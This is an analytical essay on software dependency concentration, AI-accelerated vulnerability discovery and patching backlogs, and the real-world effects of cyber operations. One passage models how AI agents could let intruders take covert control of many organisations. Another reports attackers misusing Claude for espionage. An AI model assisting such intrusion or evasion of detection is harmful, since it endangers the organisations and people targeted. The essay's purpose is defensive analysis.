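A software project can have many more indirect dependencies than direct ones. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) counted the dependencies of 500 popular projects from ten registries. Java projects averaged 5.4 direct dependencies and 74.9 indirect ones, while JavaScript projects averaged 30.9 and 52.8. A few very large projects raise these averages.

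Cloud computing concentrates dependence further, because customers share the running machines as well as the code. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell about 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services from Snapchat to Lloyds Bank for much of the day. The customers had changed nothing and could do little except wait. But Amazon's repair fixed the problem for all of them, whereas each user of a faulty library has to install the new version.

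### How concentrated the registries are

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped the 676,539 packages on npm, the JavaScript package registry, in April 2018. Anyone who installed an average package also trusted about 80 others, run by about 40 *maintainers*, who can publish new versions. More than 134,000 packages depended, directly or indirectly, on each of the five most influential ones, and the packages of 20 maintainers together reached more than half of the registry. A JavaScript package has all the permissions of the program that uses it, so an attacker who took over one of those maintainers' accounts could have compromised a great many programs.

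The newest large study is Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner's *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026), which covers 718,750 PyPI packages in February 2026. It estimates how much the registry as a whole would suffer if the upkeep of one package got worse. Each package has a maintenance score from 0 to 10, based on recent activity. The impact of a change in that score is

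*E* = Δ*m* × *n*

where Δ*m* is the change in the score and *n* is the number of packages that depend on this one directly or indirectly, counting the package itself. If a package with an *n* of 50,000 fell from 6 to 0, the registry would lose 300,000 points. For a package that no other package needs, the same fall would cost 6 points.

The 730 packages with the largest impact, 0.1% of the registry, account for about 80% of the total. A single person maintains 311 of them, or 43%. That share may be an overestimate, because the study treats any project under a personal account as having one maintainer. The measure also weights all dependent packages equally, whether millions of people use them or nobody has opened them in years, so real use could be more or less concentrated than these figures suggest. The 2018 figures cover a different registry and use a different measure, so the comparison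 can't show whether concentration has grown.

Known vulnerabilities are concentrated too. In *Original Sin of npm*, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) found that 21.6% of about 1.08 million npm packages had at least one known vulnerability in their network of dependencies. Of the 1,515 vulnerabilities, 23 accounted for half of the cases. A program can include a flawed function without ever using it, so the share actually at risk is probably lower.

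### One flaw or a thousand

A *monoculture* is the use of the same software by so many organisations that one flaw affects them all. Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a 1% chance of running a program with a serious flaw. The expected number of victims is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, whether they use different programs or the same one. But if they all use the same program, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 are victims and a 99% chance that none are.

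| | 1,000 separate programs | Ten programs with 100 users each | One shared program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected victims | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no victims | 0.004% | 90% | 99% |
| Chance of 100 or more victims | Practically zero | About 10% | 1% |
| Chance of 1,000 victims | Practically zero | Practically zero | 1% |

The number of victims will nearly always be between 3 and 20 with separate programs, but either none or all 1,000 with one shared program.

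This matters when harm grows faster than the number of victims. If ten hospitals lose their computers, neighbouring hospitals can take their emergency patients and outside specialists can help with repairs. If a thousand hospitals lose them on the same morning, there may be nowhere to send the patients and too few specialists to help.

In their 2003 report *CyberInsecurity*, the security expert Dan Geer and six colleagues made this argument about Microsoft Windows, which then ran on more than 90% of personal computers. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government. A trade association that included some of Microsoft's competitors published the report, and Geer soon lost his job at a security firm whose clients included Microsoft.

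But sharing has advantages that the example leaves out. A thousand organisations can pool their money and inspect one program far more thoroughly than each could inspect its own. If that cuts the chance of a serious flaw from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of victims falls from 10 to 1, although one time in a thousand the flaw still hits everyone. Developers also have to write only one repair. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting about 140 npm maintainers would halve the risk from stolen accounts. Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries can benefit every program that uses those libraries in the ways the proofs cover.

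Separate programs are also less independent than the example assumes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, presumably because people find the same things difficult.

Attackers search harder for a flaw that would expose a thousand users, so the chance that someone finds and uses one rises above 1%, which supports Geer's argument. For the most critical services, the middle column of the table looks like a sensible compromise. A hundred users can still pay for a good inspection, and the chance of losing everyone at once almost disappears, although the chance of losing a hundred is larger.

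### Reach and effect in six cases

The number of systems that a flaw or a bad update reaches is a poor guide to the harm it does.

| | Reach | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About 18,000 customers | Spying on about 100 companies and nine US agencies |
| Log4j, 2021 | More than 35,000 Java packages, by Google's first count | Scattered intrusions and a great deal of repair work |
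| xz, 2024 | Test versions of several Linux systems | No known victims |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Cancelled flights and hospital appointments, and losses in the billions of dollars |
| npm worms, 2025 | More than 500 packages, then about 800 | Stolen passwords and keys, and at least one large theft |
| Java, 2026 | Recent versions of Java on newer Intel and AMD servers | No mass attacks by the end of November |

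SolarWinds sells software for managing networks. In 2020, hackers got malicious code into one of its official updates. The US government blamed Russian intelligence. The hackers followed up on only about 0.6% of the customers who installed the update. They wanted to read emails and documents unnoticed, and a short list of targets was enough for that. They stayed hidden for months, until the security firm FireEye investigated a breach of its own network. The government then ordered its agencies to disconnect the software.

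Log4j is a free Java library that records what a program does. A serious vulnerability in it became public in December 2021. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported the following year that there had been fewer attacks than many experts had predicted, and that it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. Much of the burden was the work of fixing the vulnerability. One federal department spent 33,000 hours finding and updating its copies of Log4j.

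Most Linux systems include xz, a compression tool that one unpaid volunteer had been maintaining. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, became a co-maintainer, and then released versions with a backdoor, a hidden way into the machines that ran them. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual, and traced the delay to the backdoor. Linux distributors quickly went back to older versions. If Freund had ignored the delay, the backdoor might well have reached ordinary servers within months.

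The most disruptive of the six was an accident. CrowdStrike sells security software, and on 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. Customers could delay new versions of the program itself, but not this kind of update, so their own controls on software changes didn't protect them. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Microsoft estimated that fewer than 1% of Windows computers had crashed, but the damage was great because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them.

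The npm worms were malicious programs that spread by themselves from one developer's packages to another's. Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency company, linked the theft of about $8.5 million to the second wave. GitHub, which owns npm, removed infected packages and tightened the rules for publishing. In a separate attack that September, thieves altered npm packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. Developers noticed within hours, and the thieves apparently made no more than about a thousand dollars.

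### The Java vulnerability of November 2026

In November 2026 the security firm Calif used AI to find a vulnerability in the software that runs Java programs. Calif says one of its researchers found the flaw in an hour and developed a first working exploit in two more (Greig 2026, *CISA warns of 'Java4Shell,' an AI-found Java bug*). The AI cost less than $200. Calif had also used AI to find serious flaws in PHP the month before.

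Several companies distribute their own versions of Java, but these all build on the same underlying code, so the choice of versions gave customers little protection from a critical vulnerability. CERT-SE's *Kritisk sårbarhet i Oracle Java* (2026), a notice from Sweden's cyber response team, lists Amazon's, Microsoft's, SAP's and Red Hat's versions as affected along with Oracle's.

The Java4Shell flaw affects only Java 17 and later, on recent Intel and AMD servers, according to CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026). The figure stressed in news reports, that about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use Java, therefore overstates the flaw's reach. Standard versions of Java 8 and 11, which many organisations still run, do not have it. Slow updating accidentally preserved some diversity in the software, although old versions have weaknesses of their own.

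*How Java4shell Cybersecurity Bug Threatens Organizations* (Silverman, 2026) reports that researchers used the flaw to break into default test installations of several business products, including Keycloak, which handles logins for other programs. But Calif said that there was no universal exploit for affected servers and that each system might need different steps.

The patch was ready when the flaw became public, but many products contain their own copy of Java, so one patch could not fix them all. *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Cisco, Red Hat and others were still working on fixes two days later. Attackers had begun trying to use the flaw, but nobody had confirmed a successful attack. CrowdSec still saw no mass exploitation on 30 November, but that is an early result, and its monitoring might miss a careful attack on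 a few targets.

### Will AI make software more alike?

A few AI models now write code for a great many companies. If the models favour the same libraries, more of the world's software will depend on those libraries. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models strongly favour Python and widely used libraries, and warned of a feedback loop in which popular tools become more popular. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) points out that a coding tool's preference for a library spreads across many projects, which no single developer's choice could do.

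Agents working on real projects look less uniform. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests by agents and found 3,988 different outside libraries in them. But only 1.3% of the pull requests added a new dependency, so much of this variety probably reflects choices people had made earlier.

*Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026) avoided that problem by having three agents do the same programming tasks from scratch. The agents' lists of dependencies overlapped by as little as 7%, and an agent rarely repeated its own list on a second run. Some of this variety was error, since the lists included packages the program never used and left out others it needed.

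This variety does not make the choices safe. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared 117,062 dependency changes by agents and people. Agents chose a version with an already known vulnerability 2.46% of the time. On balance, their changes made projects slightly less secure (net score −98), while people's made them more secure (+1,316).

AI also makes it easy to write a small tool instead of depending on someone else's. *What Fable Actually Chooses* tested Claude Fable 5 with requests such as "add caching" (keeping results ready for reuse) in four small starter projects. The model wrote its own code in 21.4% of its choices, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For caching, the share rose from zero to 57%. But when Fable did choose an outside product, in some categories it always chose the same one: GitHub's service in all 55 cases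 for automated building and testing, and Stripe in all 21 for payments. The publisher sells advice to toolmakers, and starter projects are weak evidence of what a bank would do. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a model can replace a small library in minutes but can't replace a payment network. If the pattern holds more widely, organisations will depend less on thousands of small packages and more on a few large services.

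Code that an AI writes for one company alone may still have the same flaws as other companies' code. Suppose one model writes a separate login system for each of 10,000 companies and tends to make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's students did. This would be worse than sharing a library, because the companies would have no common supplier to repair the flaw.

Nobody seems to have measured how common this is. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of 50 long-lived projects from 2021, 2024 and 2026 and found no consistent rise in similarity, with a fall in the Java projects. But the study measured how much functions resembled each other within projects, and much of the code in such projects predates AI coding tools. New programs at different companies could be growing more alike without affecting this result.

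Cheap AI search also weakens the protection that comes from running different software. Suppose examining any program costs $200, as the Java search did. Examining 1,000 separate programs, each with a 1% chance of a serious flaw, would cost $200,000 and yield about ten victims, at $20,000 each. Examining one program shared by 1,000 users would cost $200 for a 1% chance of 1,000 victims, or $20 per expected victim. Separate programs make each victim a thousand times more expensive to reach, but a criminal might still pay $20,000 to get into a bank. The real cost would be higher, because outsiders usually can't read a company's private code and Calif's figure leaves out its researchers' time.

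### Disruption is easier than control

Improving shared software has a large effect and faces few obstacles. An AI agent that helps maintain one of the 730 most influential Python packages needs only the maintainers' consent, and its improvements reach other programs as they update. An agent that improves a single bank's software has to get through that bank's change control, and its work has a much smaller effect.

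Disruption is also comparatively easy. An attacker can disable computers without knowing who owns them or what they are for, and CrowdStrike accidentally disrupted computers on several continents. But the attacker can't easily choose the victims or predict the consequences, and the damage attracts immediate attention.

Controlling particular organisations takes much more work. An intruder has to learn how each network is arranged, find the accounts or documents that matter, and use them without being noticed. The SolarWinds hackers did this for about a hundred companies out of 18,000 customers. If a shortage of skilled staff limited them, AI agents could greatly raise that number, because many copies can study different networks at once.

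The need to stay hidden would then become the tighter limit. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per month of noticing the intruder, and the first to notice warns all the others. With 100 organisations, the intruder has a 37% chance of staying hidden for a month (0.99^100). With 1,000, the chance is 0.004%. An intruder who wants lasting control therefore has a reason to target few organisations, however many agents are available.

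The known cases may make control look harder than it is, because they leave out operations that nobody has discovered. The xz backdoor would have been one of these if Freund had not investigated a half-second delay in SSH logins.

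## Do vulnerabilities found by AI give lasting access, or are they patched away?

A vulnerability that an attacker finds with AI will probably be patched sooner than it would have been ten years ago, because many other people now search the same software with similar models. But a replacement is easier to find, many machines never receive the patch, and a patch doesn't remove an intruder who has already got in.

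### Four separate delays

The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. In early 2017, after someone had stolen the agency's exploit, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. On 12 May, the WannaCry worm used it to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, although most of their owners could have installed the patch two months earlier.

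How long a flaw gives access depends on four delays.

| Delay | What ends it | In the Windows case | Effect of better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until someone else finds the flaw | An independent search, or a leak | More than five years, ended by a theft | Shorter, if others have similar models |
| Until a patch exists | The maker writes, tests and releases one | Probably weeks | Mixed: faster patches, but more flaws to fix |
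| Until the owner installs it | The owner updates each machine | Over two months for WannaCry's victims | Small where people must approve and schedule updates |
| Until the owner removes an intruder already inside | An investigation, then new passwords and clean machines | Different for each victim | Mixed: AI can help the intruder hide and the owner search |

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers use before the software's maker knows about it. An *n-day* has a public patch, but attackers can still use it against any machine that hasn't installed the patch. The NSA used the Windows flaw as a zero-day, and WannaCry later used it as an n-day.

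### How long flaws stayed secret before AI

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), the security researcher Eric Rescorla doubted that searching for flaws makes software safer. He studied when people reported flaws in several common programs and found no clear sign that the reports slowed as a program aged. If a program still has many flaws, fixing a few hardly improves it. A well-meaning researcher would also rarely find the same flaw as a criminal, so publishing the flaw would mostly help criminals attack people who hadn't patched.

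Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of the operating system OpenBSD. People reported 140 vulnerabilities over seven and a half years, and 62% of these were already in the code when the study began. Reports of the old flaws became less frequent over time, which suggests that the supply was slowly running down. The first half of these old flaws took more than two and a half years to be reported. OpenBSD's developers care about security more than most, so ordinary software may do worse.

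Neither study could show how long a flaw stays useful to someone who keeps it secret. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart had access to a rare private collection of zero-days. Federal Times describes it as more than 200 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, 40% of which were still unknown to the public. Ablon and Bogart report that after a year, outsiders had found and published about 5.7% of a given stockpile.

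If outsiders find a fraction *r* of the flaws each year, the share still secret after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. Setting this to one half gives the half-life:

*t* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *r*)

With *r* at 5.7%, the half-life is 11.8 years. With *r* at 50%, it is one year.

The 12-year figure is probably too long, even for that period. If flaws were lost at a steady 5.7% a year, they would last about 17 years on average, but RAND estimated the average at 6.9 years. A steady rate of loss with that 6.9-year average fits RAND's data fairly well and gives a half-life of about 4.8 years. At that rate, a quarter of flaws would last less than 2.0 years and a quarter more than 9.6, compared with RAND's figures of 1.51 and 9.5. RAND calculated the 5.7% and 6.9-year figures in different ways, and Herr and Ablon warn in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the rediscovery rate depends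 heavily on the period examined.

Others gave shorter estimates of how long vulnerabilities stay secret. The head of Exodus Intelligence, a company that sells zero-days, put the average closer to one year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated in 2017 that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities have a second discoverer within a year, which implies a half-life of three to four years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of government secrecy worry that a hostile intelligence service will find the same flaw and also keep it secret.

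### Do different searchers now find the same flaws?

AI should speed up rediscovery, since thousands of people can run the same model on the same code. There are some signs of this. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracks the flaws Anthropic has found with its models. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, takes this as evidence that if a flaw is left long enough, others will find it first. But Anthropic updates its list in large batches, so the jump may partly reflect record-keeping. A flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, is a clearer case. According to VulnCheck, another AI company, AISLE, had found it and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

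Nobody seems to have repeated RAND's measurement since AI search became common, so a half-life of a year or less is only a reasonable guess. It also wouldn't apply to flaws that only one company's unreleased model can find, because nobody else is likely to find those until they have a model about as good.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability in October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Someone with a private model may therefore have an advantage for only months, whereas the NSA had its Windows flaw for years.

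### Why faster patching may leave software no safer

Even if people find and fix flaws faster, programmers keep adding new ones. Suppose programmers add *c* vulnerabilities to a large program each year, and people find and remove a fraction *d* of the stock. If the stock is *S*, it grows by *c* and shrinks by *d* × *S*, so it stops changing when

*S* = *c* / *d*

If a program gains 100 new flaws a year and loses 10% of its existing ones, the total settles at 1,000. If AI doubles both rates, the total still settles at 1,000 (200 / 0.2). The program is no safer than before, but the average flaw lasts five years instead of ten. Attackers who rely on one particular flaw therefore lose it sooner, but those who can keep finding new ones have as many to choose from as before.

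The model also predicts how each change would affect the number of flaws removed each year. If only *d* doubles, people remove 200 flaws in the first year instead of 100, because they search the same stock twice as effectively. The number then falls back towards 100 a year as the stock shrinks to 500. If only *c* doubles, removals and the stock both rise slowly over many years. A sudden jump in discoveries followed by a decline would therefore be good news, provided that people keep searching equally hard.

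In reality, some flaws are much easier to find than others. The easy ones are found first, so *d* falls for those that remain, until a better model can find more of them. Meanwhile, developers who use AI agents write several times as much code as before. If *c* rises fourfold and *d* only doubles, the stock of flaws doubles.

### What Mythos added

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to everyone. The company gave selected companies and open-source projects access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software first.

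Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. Mythos Preview showed a real jump in exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

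The evidence on discovery was less clear. At 21 major software organisations, disclosures of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use of Anthropic's models, so the partners were also searching much harder. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. And Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a data-transfer tool that developers had already scanned with other AI systems.

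Greater skill at building exploits still matters to defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview wastes less of reviewers' time. It also lets attackers build exploits faster. RAND found a median of 22 days to build an exploit, whereas Calif needed about two hours for the Java flaw of November 2026.

Models have improved further since the spring. In October, an unreleased Anthropic model combined several flaws into working demonstration attacks on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, according to TECH+'s *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026). This was research, and nobody had seen the exploits used in real attacks.

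### A hundred thousand flaws in a year

By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares this with another count of 97,664, and with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people using AI to search for vulnerabilities. In *AI Vulnerability Finding*, the security expert Schneier (2026) quoted a claim that people had found 3% of all recorded critical flaws in one month. One reader replied that the flaws had always been there and that people were now fixing them faster than ever.

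In the stock model's terms, the reader was saying that *d* had risen. The timing supports this. Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, a rise much too fast for new code alone to explain. By early November, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs that the surge of AI-prompted patches had peaked, according to a headline that Hendrix and Faler list. That could mean the stock of findable flaws in Linux is shrinking. But a few months of one project's experience can't show this for software in general, and the next model may start another surge.

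Attackers have also exploited more flaws, though the increase is smaller. They exploited 141 separate vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig 2026, *Google*). The monthly average rose from 10.5 to 18 (Mascellino 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Secret flaws, or zero-days, rose from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, with a jump to 22 in August. The rest were n-days, flaws that already had a patch, and these grew much faster, from about 2.5 a month to about 7.

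VulnCheck's broader count shows that attackers consistently use about 1.4% of published flaws. At a steady share, twice as many published flaws still means twice as many exploited flaws to defend against. The flaws that AI finds are also more serious on average. Google estimated that 50% of them let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers mostly point their agents at important software.

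Few attacks so far have relied on secret flaws that criminals found with AI. In May, Google described the first confirmed case, in which a criminal group had planned to use such a flaw against many targets at once. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the criminals' own errors probably spoiled the plan, and the software's maker has since released a patch. Skilled groups would leave fewer traces of AI use, so Google may have missed other cases.

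### Waiting for someone to write the patch

Anthropic's public figures show how much slower it is to fix vulnerabilities than to find them. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
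| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled even though the share of flaws with a patch doubled. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in 164 days, or just over three a day. At that rate, the November backlog alone would take nearly four years to clear. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports were only weeks old.

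VulnCheck gives a lower figure of 217 fixes and calls the programme a failure. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted only flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's list, while the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Neither figure includes the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products, which could be the larger part of the benefit.

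The reports cover only a fraction of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had flagged. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% of the ones they reviewed. Anthropic calls this human review the slowest step, and says it has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. Since October it has also offered unreviewed reports to projects that want them, which leaves the reviewing to maintainers, who are often volunteers. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 such reports and confirmed only six, all minor.

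The delay matters because Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. If the gap of six to seven months applies to Mythos Preview, models that anyone can download would match it between early October and early November 2026. The gap could be longer, since Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. Either way, many of the flaws Anthropic reported in the spring and summer may still be unpatched when criminals get a model that can find them.

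### A patch also tells attackers where to look

Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the developers changed and work out what was wrong. Google suspects that attackers now use AI for this, because it is easier than finding new flaws. Epoch AI tested this with GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, on Firefox, whose developers publish fixes shortly before users receive them in an update. The model turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping a fix private until the update is ready, but that is difficult when a project's code is public.

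Attackers were already getting faster. The security company Mandiant estimated that the average time from a patch to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to 5 days in 2023. Organisations haven't kept up. Verizon's 2025 review of data breaches found that, over the year, they fully fixed only about 54% of the known exploited flaws in their *edge devices*, which connect their networks to the internet. The median fix took 32 days.

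Suppose a flaw affects a million machines. Owners of 5% of them never install updates, and every 30 days, half of the other machines that are still unpatched get the patch. If attackers have an exploit four days after the patch is released, about 916,000 machines are still open to it. If automatic updates cut the 30 days to three, the number falls to about 427,000. A year later, about 50,000 machines remain open in both cases, nearly all because their owners never update. Faster installation therefore greatly reduces early exposure but doesn't protect machines that are never updated.

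In two cases from 2026, AI found a flaw while working for defenders, but publishing the flaw also alerted attackers. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote support software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more groups were within seven. In November, attackers began exploiting a flaw that Anthropic's scanner had found in Drupal, a system for running websites. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave federal agencies three days to patch it (Kovacs, 2026, *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks*).

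A bank's change control process normally takes far longer than three days, and hurried patches can cause outages of their own. Some owners of old routers or medical scanners can't patch at all because the maker no longer supplies updates.

### Access that survives the patch

An intruder who gets in through a flaw can keep access after it is patched by copying passwords, creating new accounts or installing a hidden program. When attackers were exploiting flaws in Citrix's NetScaler equipment in September 2026, Mandiant's chief technology officer advised customers to check for intruders before patching, because the patch alone might not remove them. In 2023 the security company Barracuda told customers to replace hacked email equipment, even if they had already patched it.

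Most organisations find intruders fairly quickly. According to Mandiant, the median time an intruder goes unnoticed fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024. Some of that fall came from ransomware, because attackers reveal themselves when they demand a ransom. Patient spies stay hidden much longer. US agencies reported in 2024 that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

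An exploit that works for only a week can lead to years of access. Patching flaws sooner limits how many organisations an attacker can enter, but it hardly affects how long the attacker stays in networks they have already entered. That depends more on how carefully the owners watch those networks.

### Who gains in the long run?

The case for defenders is that patches accumulate. An attacker who finds a flaw has access until someone fixes it, but a defender who finds it can fix it permanently for everyone who updates. Software makers can also search their code before releasing it, using private code and designs that outsiders lack. In the stock model, this lowers *c* and raises *d*. Proofs and safer programming languages can remove whole classes of flaws at once. As Google wrote more of Android's new code in such languages, the share of Android vulnerabilities that came from memory errors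 fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

How much patching helps depends on how many flaws there are, which is the question that divided Rescorla from Ozment and Schechter. Rediscovery offers a way to estimate that number. Suppose two teams search the same program independently. One finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about 40% of all flaws, which makes the total about 200. If only two flaws were on both lists, the estimate would be 4,000, and fixing everything the two teams found would barely help.

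Two teams using similar AI models tend to find the same flaws, so an estimate of the total number of flaws that assumes the teams search independently will be too low. But defenders mainly need to find the flaws that attackers would find, so it helps them if the attackers' models tend to find and miss the same flaws as their own. A rapid rise in rediscovery would therefore be bad for anyone with a secret stock of exploits and good for everyone else.

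The argument that attackers gain lasting access rests on how slowly patches are installed. Anthropic notes that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from n-days, which are flaws that have already been disclosed but remain unpatched on many machines. AI has made it much cheaper to turn a patch into an exploit, but it hasn't made hospitals or factories much quicker to update their machines. Rescorla worried in 2005 that finding more flaws could make things worse, and this applies fully to owners who can't install the patches, because attackers can learn of another way in from each one.

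Both cases are correct, but for different equipment. Browsers, phones and cloud services update quickly and often automatically, and large companies constantly search them for vulnerabilities, so defenders will probably have the advantage there within a few years. Routers, industrial controllers and old business programs may stay open to attack for as long as people use them. The risk looks highest over the next year or two, because attackers will have models like Mythos Preview before most maintainers have worked through their backlogs.

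### Flaws in encryption methods

If AI finds a weakness in an encryption method, fixing it will take much longer than fixing an ordinary bug. Developers can correct a bug in one encryption program in days, but a weakness in the method affects every program that uses it, including those proven to match the standard. Cryptographers then have to agree on a different method, and any two machines that communicate must both support it before either can stop using the old one.

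Replacing a weak cryptographic method has taken decades in the past. SHA-1 is a method that produces a short fingerprint of a file, which computers use to check that nobody has altered the file. Researchers showed in 2005 that it was weaker than its designers intended, and in 2017 others produced two different files with the same fingerprint. NIST has given US federal agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it. Replacing the methods that a future quantum computer could break is following a similar timetable. NIST asked for proposals in 2016, published the first standards in 2024, and plans to retire the old methods by 2035.

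AI could shorten some of this work by finding every place where a company uses an old method and rewriting the code. It can't easily replace a method built into the chips in bank cards, cars and satellites. If a weakness let someone read encrypted messages, replacing the method would protect only new messages. Anyone who had already copied the old ones could still read them.

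## What can cyber operations achieve in the world?

Hackers have stolen billions of dollars in a few hours and wiped half a million computers in one attack, but no known cyber attack has won a war or brought down a government by itself. Sceptics say this is partly because a serious attack takes months or years of skilled work. AI can now do much of that work. But the sceptics' other reasons have little to do with skill: victims repair the damage, governments retaliate, and cyber attacks cannot occupy territory.

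### Four kinds of effect

Intruders can steal information, steal money, stop a service from working or take control of physical equipment.

| Effect | Case | Preparation | Scale | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing information | Russian spying on Ukraine and others, 2025–26 | Unknown | More than 20 organisations targeted, hundreds of gigabytes taken | Permanent, since nobody can take a secret back |
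| Stealing money | Binance, October 2026 | Four to five months | About $6.3 billion | Nearly four hours, with about 45% of the money frozen afterwards |
| Disrupting services | NotPetya, June 2017 | Six months | About 500,000 computers in Ukraine, and victims in 65 countries | Permanent loss of data |
| Controlling equipment | Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | About five years | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges | Months |
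| Controlling equipment | Ukrainian power grid, December 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power | Six hours |

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the spying case, in which the hackers used Claude. Anthropic links them to Midnight Blizzard, the group Western governments blame for the SolarWinds operation. The hackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. Outsiders can't easily judge how useful this material was, since a development kit, for example, helps an army only if its engineers can use it to build something.

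The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, may be the largest financial theft ever. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the hackers began in June by getting into employees' computers. One engineer had gone through a sham job interview, including a video meeting with the head of an invented company. Binance says about $2.85 billion of the stolen money is frozen. AP's *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that, two weeks after the theft, US courts had authorised the government to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen funds. Binance announced the same day that it had replaced all the stolen assets (Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*).

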